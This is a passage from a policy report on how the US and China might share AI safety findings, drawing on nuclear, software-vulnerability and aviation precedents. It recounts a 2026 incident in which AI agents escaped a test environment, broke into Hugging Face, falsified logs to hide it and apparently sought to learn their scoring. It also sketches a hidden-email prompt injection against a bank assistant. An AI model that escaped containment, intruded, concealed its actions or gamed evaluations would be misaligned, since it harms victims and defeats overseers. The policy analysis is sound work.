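A low threshold would produce more messages, many of them about trivial events, and would reveal more about each country's laboratories. A high threshold would leave the channel unused for years, so its staff would get little practice. Triolo's trigger seems the better starting point, because the victim often can't tell during the first few days how much damage an intruder has done.

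Each country needs to name an office that can receive an alert at any hour. The United States has several candidates: the Treasury leads the talks, CAISI understands the models, and the NSA has the classified results. In China, the CAC, the industry ministry or the police might expect to receive the alerts. Triolo thinks the job would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps at existing AI safety institutions. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, argues that some incidents, such as AI affecting nuclear command systems, should quickly bring the two leaders into contact.

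The sender must also be able to leave out sensitive details. A warning about a runaway agent can list the addresses it is using and give instructions for blocking it without describing how the model works. Secrecy rules could delay even this short version unless officials have agreed in advance on what it may contain. Triolo thinks whether the channel lasts depends on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

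Finally, the recipient has to reply, at least so the sender knows that somebody competent has read the message. The recipient may also have questions, and only the recipient can confirm that blocking the agent has worked.

### The Hugging Face break-in with a Chinese victim

The best available test of these arrangements is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, the American model-sharing site. Agents built on OpenAI models broke in after getting out of their test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that nearly 700 agents were involved and that they tried to conceal their activity by falsifying logs. METR investigated independently and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation would score them.

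Suppose the victim had instead been Alibaba's ModelScope, the Chinese counterpart of Hugging Face. The left side of the table gives the real dates, from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and Fortune's coverage of the investigations. The right side is hypothetical and assumes the investigation would have taken just as long.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What it would mean for a Chinese victim |
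|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face | Alibaba sees an intrusion and reports it to the Chinese authorities within hours |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | The world learns of the intrusion, but investigators have not yet traced it to OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them | Washington can warn Beijing, if OpenAI tells Washington |
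| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research publish their findings | Beijing gets an account from outside the company and the US government |

An American warning could not have stopped the break-in, because OpenAI did not identify its agents until 20 July, nine days after the attack began and a week after it ended. An immediate warning could still have helped Alibaba look for stolen passwords and any access the agents had left behind.

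The most dangerous period would have been the week before OpenAI identified its agents. Chinese investigators would have seen hundreds of intruders working together, perhaps from American cloud servers. They would have had good reason to suspect the NSA, and some Chinese officials would presumably have wanted to retaliate. American officials who knew nothing about the test could have truthfully denied responsibility, but their denial would have looked like a lie once investigators traced the attack to a company in California.

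During that week, the most useful message would have gone from China to the United States. China could have sent the times and network addresses of the intrusion and asked whether an American laboratory was running a test. With those details, OpenAI might have found the answer in its own records before 20 July. A channel designed only for countries to report their own incidents would not cover this exchange. Even a channel that did cover it would be useless if the US government did not know which laboratories to ask or could not get a quick answer from them.

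OpenAI could then have told the US government, but in July no law specifically required this and the October guidance did not yet exist. The company might have hesitated to report a failure that could lead to an export order like the one against Anthropic a month earlier. If it did report, officials would have had to agree that the event was serious enough to pass on. The event would clearly meet Triolo's trigger but might not meet Chan's, because a break-in at a model-sharing site does not necessarily cause serious physical or economic harm.

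China would also have needed a reason to believe the explanation. "Our test agents wanted to find out how they would be scored" is roughly what METR later concluded, but it would have sounded absurd coming from a rival government in July. The US government could have supported the explanation with a few details that only the intruder was likely to know, such as the order in which the agents entered particular servers. Alibaba could have checked these against its own logs. A match would not have proved that nobody ordered the attack, since a government hacker would have known the same details. The full transcripts would have been better evidence, but they might have revealed the cyber test, the vulnerabilities involved and OpenAI's security arrangements.

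A laboratory could also warn the affected company directly. The October guidance asks laboratories to notify every party whose systems an agent has compromised, even if that party was not the final target. It also recommends sharing timelines and transcripts with the victim's security team. If OpenAI had followed this advice, its engineers would have contacted Alibaba's engineers, who could have acted immediately. Export lawyers might object to sending some of the transcripts, but a direct message would probably be better for containing damage than one passed through a treasury secretary and a vice premier. The governments would still need their own channel to prevent retaliation.

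VOA reports that Australia has said an agent from the US company OpenAI breached an Australian government health data portal. Because Australia is an American ally, there was much less risk of anyone mistaking the breach for a state attack than if the portal had been Chinese.

### China's two-day rule for software flaws

China's rules on software vulnerabilities show that a country can impose a strict duty to report at home while restricting what people may share abroad. The industry ministry, the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security issued the rules jointly, and they took effect on 1 September 2021. Article 7 gives companies two days to report a flaw in their own products to the industry ministry's platform. Article 9 forbids anyone to give unpublished details to foreign organisations or individuals, except the maker of the affected product. A researcher in Hangzhou may therefore tell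 Microsoft about an unpublished flaw in Windows but may not warn a German hospital that uses Windows.

The best-known case came within three months. On 24 November 2021, Chen Zhaojun of Alibaba Cloud told the Apache Software Foundation, an American nonprofit, about a flaw in Log4j, a free component that records events in programs written in Java. An attacker could take over a server by getting it to record a particular line of text. Log4j was in so much software that security experts considered the flaw one of the most serious ever found. Apache's volunteers worked on a repair, and the flaw became public on 9 December.

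The Chinese industry ministry learned about the flaw that day from other security organisations. On 22 December, Chinese media reported that the ministry had suspended Alibaba Cloud from its information-sharing partnership for six months for not promptly reporting the flaw. Alibaba Cloud said it had not realised at first how serious it was.

The warning from China to the United States had worked well. An engineer found the problem and privately told the people who could fix it, which the rules allowed. The ministry complained that Alibaba had not reported the problem to the Chinese government. It is debatable whether Article 7 required that report, because it applies to makers of products and Alibaba only used Log4j. Chinese companies probably learned from the penalty that they should inform the government regardless of the rule's exact wording.

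Evidence of the rule's effects on disclosure is weaker than the suspicions about them. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* (2022) argued that Chinese state hackers' growing use of previously unknown flaws probably reflected the rule's first full year. The timing fits, but it doesn't show that the ministry supplied any of the flaws. Cary and Del Rosso's *Sleight of Hand* (2023), a report for the Atlantic Council, provides better evidence of how flaws could reach the hackers. It found that the ministry's reporting system shares vulnerabilities with organisations connected to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency. Nobody can count the warnings that Chinese researchers decided not to send abroad, but some researchers still send them, since foreign software companies continue to credit researchers in China with finding flaws.

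The clearest effect on information flowing into China came in 2025. Microsoft has a programme that gives security companies advance details of flaws so they can prepare defences. After hackers attacked its SharePoint software that summer, Microsoft investigated whether a participant had leaked such details. It then stopped giving sample attack code to participants in countries that require companies to report vulnerabilities to the government, including China, and switched to giving them a general written description. China's reporting rule had given Microsoft a reason to tell Chinese defenders less, although the company did not publicly establish that any of them had leaked details.

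An American duty to report AI incidents could cause the same distrust if the reports went mainly to the NSA, which also breaks into foreign networks. A Chinese laboratory might hesitate to warn an American company about a weakness if the company then had to report it to an intelligence agency. Foreigners would find the system somewhat easier to trust if reports went to CAISI first and a rule allowed their use only for repairing the problem. Many would still doubt that the NSA obeyed the rule, just as Americans would doubt a similar promise from China.

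### The treaty after Chernobyl

Governments have previously agreed on a warning system for accidents that cross borders. A reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear power station, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The outside world began to learn of it two days later, when a worker set off a radiation alarm at the Forsmark power station in Sweden. Swedish officials traced the radiation to the Soviet Union, and Moscow admitted the accident that evening.

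Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which took effect on 27 October 1986. The United States and China both belong to it. It settles most of the questions the AI agreement leaves open.

Article 1 of the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires a country to give notice when radioactive material escapes, or is likely to, and may cross a border in a way that could affect another country's radiological safety. Under Article 2, the country must notify those that may be affected "forthwith", either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and give the time, place and nature of the accident. Article 5 lists the further information it should provide, such as the probable cause, weather conditions and protective measures. Article 6 requires it to answer requests for more information promptly.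 Under Article 7, every member names a contact point, and the IAEA keeps one available at all times.

The treaty doesn't require countries to report accidents with nuclear weapons, the most secret part of the subject, but Article 3 lets them do so voluntarily. The AI channel could make a similar exception for military systems. The September summit had already dealt with military emergencies separately, through a planned memorandum on crisis communications between the two armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The weakness of such an exception is that a victim can't always tell a military AI agent from a civilian one.

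The Convention has not always made countries candid. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel, but Russia denied that the plant had had an accident. The amounts in Europe were too small to harm health there, so Russia could have argued that it had no duty to notify anyone. The Convention has no penalty for a country that fails to report an accident.

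Even so, the rest of Europe knew that something had happened and roughly where. AI incidents leave weaker evidence. A victim can usually see that someone has entered its network, but the traffic may come through rented servers in several countries and does not show whether a person or an AI agent is behind it. Governments also know where their nuclear reactors are, but not necessarily which company is running a thousand agents at any given time. An AI treaty with the same wording as the nuclear one would therefore be harder to obey and easier to evade, at least until laboratories had to report their own incidents.

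The nuclear articles on contact points, the basic contents of a warning, and follow-up questions would be easier to adapt, because none of them requires the United States and China to agree on which models are safe or to accept each other's certificates.

### Would anyone answer?

Earlier communication channels between the two countries have often failed when relations were bad. On 1 April 2001, an American surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot. The American plane made an emergency landing in China, and US diplomats struggled for hours to reach a Chinese official who would talk to them.

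China has also suspended talks to express its anger. In May 2014, the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking, and China immediately suspended a cybersecurity working group that had existed for about a year. After Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended cooperation in five other areas, including drugs and climate change. When the US military shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country in February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart the same day. In July 2024, China suspended arms control talks because of American weapons sales to Taiwan.

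Other channels faded without a dramatic break. In September 2015, the two countries agreed to help each other investigate cybercrime and to set up a hotline for requests that ran into difficulty. Ministers had met three times by the end of 2016. The Trump administration reorganised the talks, which were held once in the new form, in October 2017, and then lapsed. The two countries held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but did not hold a second round before President Biden left office.

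These failures had different causes, so they would have needed different remedies. A named office with permission to speak could have helped in 2001, when part of the problem was that nobody wanted to take responsibility. Such an office would not have been enough in 2023, when the minister refused the call for political reasons. The cybercrime hotline needed officials who would keep using it after a change of president.

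The new AI channel faced a similar quarrel almost immediately. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, to stop Chinese companies from using them through data centres in other countries. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The presidents still met three days later, and Xi called for more communication on AI safety. The dispute did not immediately end the AI dialogue, but both leaders had strong reasons to protect a summit that was already under way.

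The AI dialogue's link with trade may be the greater danger. Bessent leads the American side of the dialogue, and his department helped draft the new chip rule, The Straits Times reports. He could therefore be defending the chip rule and asking China for help with an AI incident in the same week. The US-China trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. If the trade talks collapse, an AI dialogue that belongs to the same mechanism could end too.

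This arrangement has advantages. Bessent and He already know each other, and both have direct access to their presidents. A new technical office might have trouble getting anyone's attention. But Bessent and He could keep the policy talks for themselves and give the incident line to permanent staff, who would answer it whatever happened to the tariffs.

The United States and Russia have kept some technical messages separate from politics. Under a 1988 agreement, they notify each other before launching long-range ballistic missiles, mainly through permanent offices called nuclear risk reduction centres. In 2023, during the war in Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in New START, the main treaty limiting the two countries' nuclear weapons, but said it would continue the launch notifications. Both countries had a direct interest in preventing a missile test from being mistaken for an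 attack, and their staff had been exchanging these messages for decades.

The staff of an AI channel could build the same habit before a real emergency by exchanging a test message every week and occasionally practising with an invented incident, such as an AI agent running out of control on a hospital network. If a weekly message went unanswered, they would know that the line was broken or that someone in the other capital had told staff not to reply.

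## International bodies and countries between the two systems

Most countries have no frontier model of their own, and many use both American and Chinese models. They depend largely on tests run by others to learn about those models' flaws, so the split between the two testing systems affects them too.

Governments usually share sensitive findings on condition that the recipient doesn't pass them on. If CAISI told Japan's institute in confidence how to bypass an American model's safeguards, the institute would need Washington's permission to warn a Chinese developer whose model had the same weakness. American export rules can have a similar effect, because sending controlled American technology from one foreign country to another counts as a "reexport" and may need its own licence.

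A country between the two systems can rely on one side's tests, run both sets, or build its own from parts of each. Relying on one side is cheapest, but China's filing tests don't measure a model's hacking ability, and CAISI has published few assessments of particular models since the summer. Running both costs more, and somebody still has to decide how to treat a model that passes the Chinese tests but draws an American warning. Building a new set requires experts, and most governments have very few.

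International efforts could spare these countries some of the work. The main ones are a network of government testing institutes, the ISO/IEC committee on AI, two UN bodies, a new organisation in Shanghai, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of published research. None of them includes both the US and Chinese governments and also exchanges confidential findings.

| Forum | United States | China | What participants exchange | What they withhold |
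|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Founding member | Not a member | Test methods, software and joint test results | Hazardous test data and jailbreaks from the public; some results from one another |
| ISO/IEC committee on AI | Runs the secretariat | Member; leads a working group | Draft standards, definitions and procedures | Incident reports and results for particular models |
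| UN scientific panel | Voted against appointing its members, two of whom are American | Supports it; has two experts on it | Assessments of published research | Unpublished government and company findings |
| UN Global Dialogue | Sent working-level officials | Supports UN-led governance | Policy positions | Detailed technical findings |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Not a member | Founder and host | Planned training, joint projects and work on standards | Anything military; no known rules on safety findings |
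| International AI Safety Report | Reportedly did not back the 2026 edition | Reportedly backed it | Reviews of published research | Confidential test results |

### What the International Network shares

The Network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. They dropped "safety" from the name after meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and Britain became coordinator, according to the British government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

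The United States takes part in the Network partly for political reasons. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the US centre wants the Network to further practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". That aim would make it awkward to invite China.

The Network's first joint guidance, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), covers automated tests of what a model can do. It advises testers to grade every model's answers by the same rules and to record each change to the instructions and its effect. The guidance would have helped the three institutes that got different scores on the same reading test. Chinese laboratories can read it too, but it leaves out tests of safeguards and studies of how much a model helps people carry out dangerous tasks. Those tests and studies are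 more likely to produce urgent findings. The guidance also leaves most problems specific to testing AI agents to other publications. Members plan to pay particular attention to agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a companion post from the Canadian government department ISED, distinguishes three audiences. The public should learn a test's purpose, method and limits. Trusted governments can receive more sensitive material, and developers may need full details of a weakness to fix it. Canada would consider sending a working jailbreak to the model's developer or to members of the Network. Under this scheme, the Chinese government would probably get only the public version, but Alibaba could get a full report on its own Qwen model if the tester considered the company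 trustworthy.

Network members also withhold some information from one another. In the Network's founding *Mission Statement*, they promised to share relevant research results "as appropriate". In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) proposes judging what is appropriate by whether the information belongs to a company and whether a leak could help somebody build or misuse a dangerous model. Testing standards, software and definitions of an incident raise little concern on either question, so Thurnherr would share them by default. Thurnherr would decide case by case whether to share detailed methods for drawing out dangerous abilities, and would keep results for unreleased models out of the Network for now, though the UK and US institutes might share them with individual allies.

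Thurnherr's caution makes sense because companies can withdraw voluntary access if an institute shares their secrets. But it means even Kenya, a member of the Network, would not hear about a dangerous model before its release. Admitting China to the Network would therefore not, by itself, give Beijing the most sensitive American results.

### Writing standards together

American and Chinese delegates already work together on the ISO/IEC committee for AI. The American National Standards Institute runs the committee's secretariat, according to ISO. The parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1, lists a Chinese convener for one working group and an American for another. China also has a national committee that mirrors the international one, and CESI runs its secretariat. Over 400 people attended the Chinese committee's Standards Week in December 2025, according to SESEC (2026), a European project that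 follows Chinese standards.

The international committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, is also involved in certification. Its *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) records that in October 2024 it backed a joint working group with ISO's committee on conformity assessment. Delegates to the group can argue about what an assessor should check.

An ISO standard often takes about three years to develop, by which time the models its drafters had in mind are out of date. That delay is tolerable for a definition of "incident" or a format for test reports, but too long for a warning. Countries on the same committee can also fail to agree, as they did over WAPI, China's wireless security standard.

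### The UN and the organisation in Shanghai

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and presented its first report in Geneva in July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) explains that the co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. The report went to the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which was open to all 193 member states. In the preparatory consultations, governments had ranked building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups had ranked safety first. The Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

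China has set up the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which it first proposed in 2025. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026 (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that the number of founders has since grown to 38 and that China became the first to ratify the agreement in November. The organisation was not yet fully operational at that point.

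Anna Sytnik of the BRICS–Russia expert council describes the agreement's terms in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Each member has one vote, and the council decides by a two-thirds majority if it cannot reach consensus. The organisation deals only with civilian AI and intends to help align technical standards. It has no permanent, independent scientific body, so if a member sent it a worrying test result, there might be nobody responsible for checking it. The agreement sets no limit on the share of funding that may come from one donor.

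Some participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise dismissed WAICO as more of an "optics exercise" and said that few African countries had joined. The claim about African membership looks wrong, since MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) counts ten African states among the first 29 signatories. WAICO may prove to be more of an optics exercise, but many of these countries use Chinese open-weight models. If they start reporting the models' failures to one another through WAICO, the United States will not be part of that exchange.

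### What each side wants from the forums

At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, President Trump opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In July, President Xi had called for shared rules and technical standards. China presents WAICO as support for UN-led governance, and Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. The United States has put more effort into Pax Silica, a coalition on chip, AI and rare-earth supply chains, which had 24 signatories by the end of June.

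*China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) argues that China uses governance forums to spread its own rules. It cites official figures showing that China sent 505 proposals to ISO and the IEC in 2025, many of them on AI and the internet. It also points to China's regional agreements and its sales of data centres and telecoms equipment, which can come with Chinese advice on regulation. If a country copied China's checks on training data, Chinese models would already comply, while an American company would have to build a special version, censor its model or leave the market.

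The commercial argument is plausible, but the number of proposals is weak evidence of influence. Wong and Fedasiuk acknowledge a debate about whether China is simply maximising volume. A Chinese proposal for a test of hidden instructions could also be good, and American delegates can judge it only if they attend. Wong and Fedasiuk want Washington to take part for a similar reason, although their concern is losing influence and markets.

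The United States could also lose information by staying out, but so far the loss is probably small. American officials can read the UN panel's report, and American experts remain active at ISO/IEC, but they miss the contact around the published work. At a UN-backed summit in Geneva in July, for example, CAICT invited organisations worldwide to pool their testing capacity and benchmarks. If laboratories in Africa and South-East Asia accept, CAICT may learn how models fail in languages that American companies seldom test. The United States missed a similar opportunity within its own Network when it did not join the third joint testing exercise.

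### Singapore between the two

Singapore has unusually good connections with both sides. It belongs to the Network and Pax Silica, and was still considering an invitation to join WAICO when Sytnik wrote. Its neighbours Indonesia, Vietnam and Brunei have signed the WAICO agreement. In September 2025, South-East Asian governments and China agreed to launch an AI safety network, according to Wong and Fedasiuk.

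Singaporean organisations use both American and Chinese models. SEA-LION, a state-funded family of models for South-East Asian languages, has versions built on Google's Gemma and on Alibaba's Qwen. The bank OCBC has used Gemma to summarise documents, Qwen to help write code and DeepSeek to analyse market trends.

Singapore concentrates on testing the finished application. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) argues that this is where users encounter AI and its risks. A bank can follow the government's voluntary Starter Kit, which covers problems such as false answers, leaks of private data and malicious prompts, and run many of the tests with Singapore's Moonshot software. It can apply the same tests to an assistant built on Gemma and one built on Qwen. These tests would show whether either assistant reveals a customer's balance to a stranger,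 but not whether the underlying model could help somebody make a pathogen. To assess dangers of that kind, Singapore needs specialised tests of the model or somebody else's results.

Singapore does not appear to have published any rule on whose AI test results it accepts. It needs one less than China does, because it doesn't require companies to get approval before they launch a chatbot. A bank in Singapore may read both CAISI's assessment of a Chinese model and the Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests of American ones, and decide how much weight to give each. In 2023 Singapore and NIST mapped their voluntary AI frameworks onto each other, which helps companies compare the requirements but doesn't commit either government to accepting the other's tests.

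Suppose Singapore's institute finds that an instruction hidden in an email makes a bank's assistant send out account details, whichever of the two models it runs on. The finding belongs to Singapore, so unless the bank's confidentiality terms prevent it, the institute can tell Google and Alibaba, share the details with the Network, and publish a general description once the developers have fixed the problem. It can do this even if the United States and China don't recognise each other's tests.

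Now suppose CAISSI discovered the trick while testing an unreleased American model and told Singapore in confidence. Singapore could protect its own banks but could not tell Alibaba without CAISSI's consent. It might test Qwen independently, find the same weakness and report that. If officials in Washington doubted that the second finding was independent of the first, they might share less next time. Singapore therefore has a reason not to report its own finding, even though it is free to do so.

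Singapore's institute may receive less information from China. If a weakness in an AI system counted as a software vulnerability, China's disclosure rules would stop a Chinese researcher from giving the institute unpublished details.

Singapore has been more successful at bringing researchers together in public. In April 2025 it hosted a conference that included people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the participants published a joint list of priorities for safety research. They did not have to share confidential information, which made the conference easier to hold but limited what it could achieve.

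Countries may find it harder to keep ties with both sides. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and WAICO in July. Sytnik reports that Washington has since drafted a warning that WAICO members could lose their place in Pax Silica. The warning was only a draft, and Pax Silica concerns supply chains more than safety tests, but a government that fears losing access to chips might also avoid technical meetings in Shanghai. American pressure also has drawbacks, since many Pax Silica signatories were already seeking reassurance about access to American models after the Fable 5 order, according to Tanner and colleagues.

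### What public science leaves out

Published research already provides some of the information that countries would share through official exchanges. The International AI Safety Report drew on more than 100 experts, with an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, according to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a release from its chair's office. Testers in Beijing or Nairobi can act on the report's findings without a treaty. Public findings also remain available when governments suspend talks, and readers can check them for mistakes.

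This works best for test methods and for weaknesses that many models share, but badly for anything urgent. The UN panel warns in its report that by the time the evidence on a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in came out quickly by the standards of scientific publishing, but that was still more than six weeks after the attack.

Some information hardly ever becomes public:

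- the questions and threshold of the classified American cyber benchmark
- detailed test data on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons
- working jailbreaks that nobody has fixed yet
- full results for models that a company has not released, or has decided not to release
- the names and scores of models that failed China's filing process
- near-misses that a company has kept to itself

Published research can replace official exchange for some items on this list. For example, researchers can describe how they built a biological test without publishing its questions. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) predicts a similar division, with some tests classified and others standardised by scientists for open use. Anyone who finds a jailbreak that hasn't been fixed still needs to report it privately to the developer.

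Near-misses are a harder problem. The World Internet Conference examined public information on 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near-misses. Some governments may have arrangements that they don't publicise. In countries without any, if a company stops an AI agent just before it escapes and tells nobody, scientists can't study the near-miss and officials can't pass on what happened.

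## How separate systems can recognise each other's findings

Two countries can rely on each other's safety work to different degrees. They can agree on a test method and each run the test themselves. They can accept data from each other's tests but decide for themselves what the data show. Or they can accept each other's certificates, which means accepting the other regulator's decisions.

| What the countries share | What it requires | What it could look like for AI |
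|---|---|---|
| Test methods | A procedure that both can read and follow | CAISSI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory run the same public biology test on the same open-weight model |
| Test data | Confidence in the other laboratory, or a way to check its results | CAISSI reads Shanghai's transcripts and draws its own conclusions about the model |
| Certificates | Confidence in the certifier, plus similar requirements and pass marks | An American agency buys a model because China has certified it |

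Sharing methods requires the least trust. The Shanghai laboratory already uses American biology tests, and no government had to agree to that. Accepting certificates requires the most trust but may provide the least information, because a regulator that accepts a certificate does not need to read the test report behind it. Two countries that exchanged methods and data but refused each other's certificates could learn more about dangerous models than two that accepted certificates without reading the reports.

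### What the aviation regulators accept

The United States and China signed an aviation safety agreement in October 2005. Their regulators, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC), took another twelve years to sign the working procedures, according to AIN's *U.S., China Take Step Forward in Cert Cooperation* (2017). In between, the FAA studied the Chinese system, partly through "shadow certification" of the ARJ21, a Chinese regional jet. In shadow certification, American staff watch a foreign regulator certify an aircraft under its own rules (FAA, 2018).

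Under the FAA's *Implementation Procedures for Airworthiness* (2017), a finding that one regulator makes under the other's rules counts as if the other had made it. In practice, the importing regulator's role depends on what it has to approve:

- It accepts minor design changes, many repairs and some replacement parts without an application.
- It approves some larger changes without a technical review, within 35 working days of confirming that the application is complete.
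- It reviews the design itself if the product is of a kind it has not seen from that country before, or if any of 15 "safety elements" apply. These include unusual uses of technology and exemptions from normal rules.

One safety element is a list of subjects on which the importing regulator wants more evidence of the other regulator's competence. The FAA's *Areas for Further Technical Confidence Building* (2017) shows how little the FAA was ready to accept without such evidence. For large airliners, the list included all rules on performance and handling in flight and on wiring, and most rules on engines and equipment. Subjects left off the list included emergency exits, cabin fire protection and lavatory doors.

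The exporting regulator can get a subject removed from the list only by showing that reviewers seldom find gaps in its work, and the importing regulator can add one only by showing that gaps are becoming more common. AI testers could copy this arrangement. CAISI might begin by accepting Chinese data on how often a model refuses harmful requests, and accept Chinese results from hacking tests only after repeating several of the tests and getting similar scores.

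The procedures also cover what happens after approval. Each regulator has to tell the other about unsafe conditions in its own country's products, immediately in an emergency, and provide failure reports on request. The importing country reports failures it sees in service. Each regulator keeps the final say over aircraft on its own register and may declare one unsafe even if the other disagrees, although it should consult first. To check that they can still trust the system, the regulators audit samples of each other's approvals and share what they find. Either can leave the arrangement with 60 days' notice.

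### An airliner without an American certificate

China certified the C919, an airliner built by the state-owned company COMAC, in September 2022, and it began carrying passengers in May 2023. It has no American certificate. Distrust may be one reason, but another may be that no American airline has ordered the C919, and under the procedures neither regulator normally reviews a foreign design without evidence of a market for it. COMAC has put more effort into getting the plane certified in Europe, which the head of the European regulator said in 2025 would take another three to six years.

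The United States is entitled to less information about an aircraft it has not certified. For example, China's duty to send the FAA mandatory safety information about a design begins once the FAA has approved that design. But the engines on China's C919 airliner come from a French-American joint venture and have American approval, so both regulators still have reason to exchange reports of engine failures.

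An airliner without FAA approval normally can't carry passengers between American cities, so American regulators can manage without knowing all its faults. But an open-weight model can reach American users within minutes of its release, whether or not anyone has approved it. Refusing to certify the model would therefore protect Americans much less than refusing to certify the airliner, and the United States would need the safety information more.

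### The 737 MAX and the value of a second regulator

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. The FAA's later review of the aircraft lists reliance on one sensor first among the safety issues (FAA (2022)).

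China grounded its MAX fleet on 11 March, the day after the second crash. The CAAC pointed out that both aircraft were nearly new and had crashed soon after take-off. China was the first country to ground the MAX, and its airlines flew 97 of the 371 in service, according to China Daily's *China joins panel to review Boeing 737 MAX aircraft*. The FAA said on 12 March that it saw no basis for a grounding, but it grounded the aircraft the next day, after satellite data showed that the two flights had followed similar paths.

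No MAX crashed during those two days, so nobody can show that the Chinese order saved lives, but it was the safer decision. The FAA wanted better data before acting, while the CAAC was willing to act because the crashes looked worryingly similar, and they turned out to have a common cause. Other countries soon followed China, which made the American position harder to defend.

Having a second regulator had not helped earlier, however. Chinese airlines could fly the MAX only because the CAAC had also approved it, as had regulators in Europe and elsewhere. An international review later found that the certification documents submitted to the FAA contained no evaluation of MCAS "as a complete and integrated function" (Shepardson and Freed, 2019, *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system*). A foreign regulator that relied on the FAA's findings would have had trouble noticing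 what the FAA had missed.

The CAAC added the most when it decided for itself whether the aircraft should keep flying. Two AI regulators that use the same benchmark, or accept each other's results without checking them, could likewise both approve a dangerous model. Some duplicated testing is worth paying for, especially if the second laboratory writes its own questions.

Cooperation also continued after the grounding. The FAA invited nine foreign authorities, including China's, to examine how it had certified the MAX's flight controls. The review's charter took effect on 1 June 2019, during the US-China trade war and about two weeks after the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the team, which included Chinese officials, met for four weeks in total and spent two weeks going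 through certification documents held by Boeing.

The team found that the FAA had followed its process for approving changes to an existing design, but that the process did not adequately consider how the changes worked together. Some of the rules applied to the MAX dated from 1967. The team concluded that complying with every regulation does not necessarily make a complex aircraft safe. The same problem could affect AI models that developers update every few weeks, since changes that look harmless individually may be dangerous together.

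The review was probably easier for China to join because members did not have to agree on their recommendations and the FAA kept the review separate from its decision about when the MAX could fly again. An international review of an AI incident could use the same terms. American and Chinese testers could examine why an agent had escaped without deciding whether its developer should release the next model.

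China's independence also hurt Boeing. The FAA cleared the MAX to fly in November 2020, but the CAAC did not approve the repairs until December 2021, and Chinese airlines resumed commercial MAX flights only in January 2023. The pandemic had reduced demand, and the United States and China were still in a trade dispute, so outsiders could not tell how much of the delay was due to safety concerns.

### The China Eastern investigation

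On 21 March 2022, a China Eastern Boeing 737-800, an older model without MCAS, dived from cruising height into a hillside in Guangxi, killing all 132 people on board. Under Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, the country where a crash happens leads the investigation, and the country that designed the aircraft may send a representative. The US National Transportation Safety Board therefore sent investigators to China, with advisers from the FAA and Boeing. Its laboratory in Washington helped Chinese investigators recover data from the flight recorders.

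In May 2022 the Wall Street Journal reported that American officials thought the data suggested somebody in the cockpit had crashed the aircraft deliberately. The CAAC said it had found no fault in the aircraft before the dive, but it had not published a final report by the third anniversary of the crash, in March 2025. Later that year it reportedly refused a request for information because disclosure might endanger national security and social stability.

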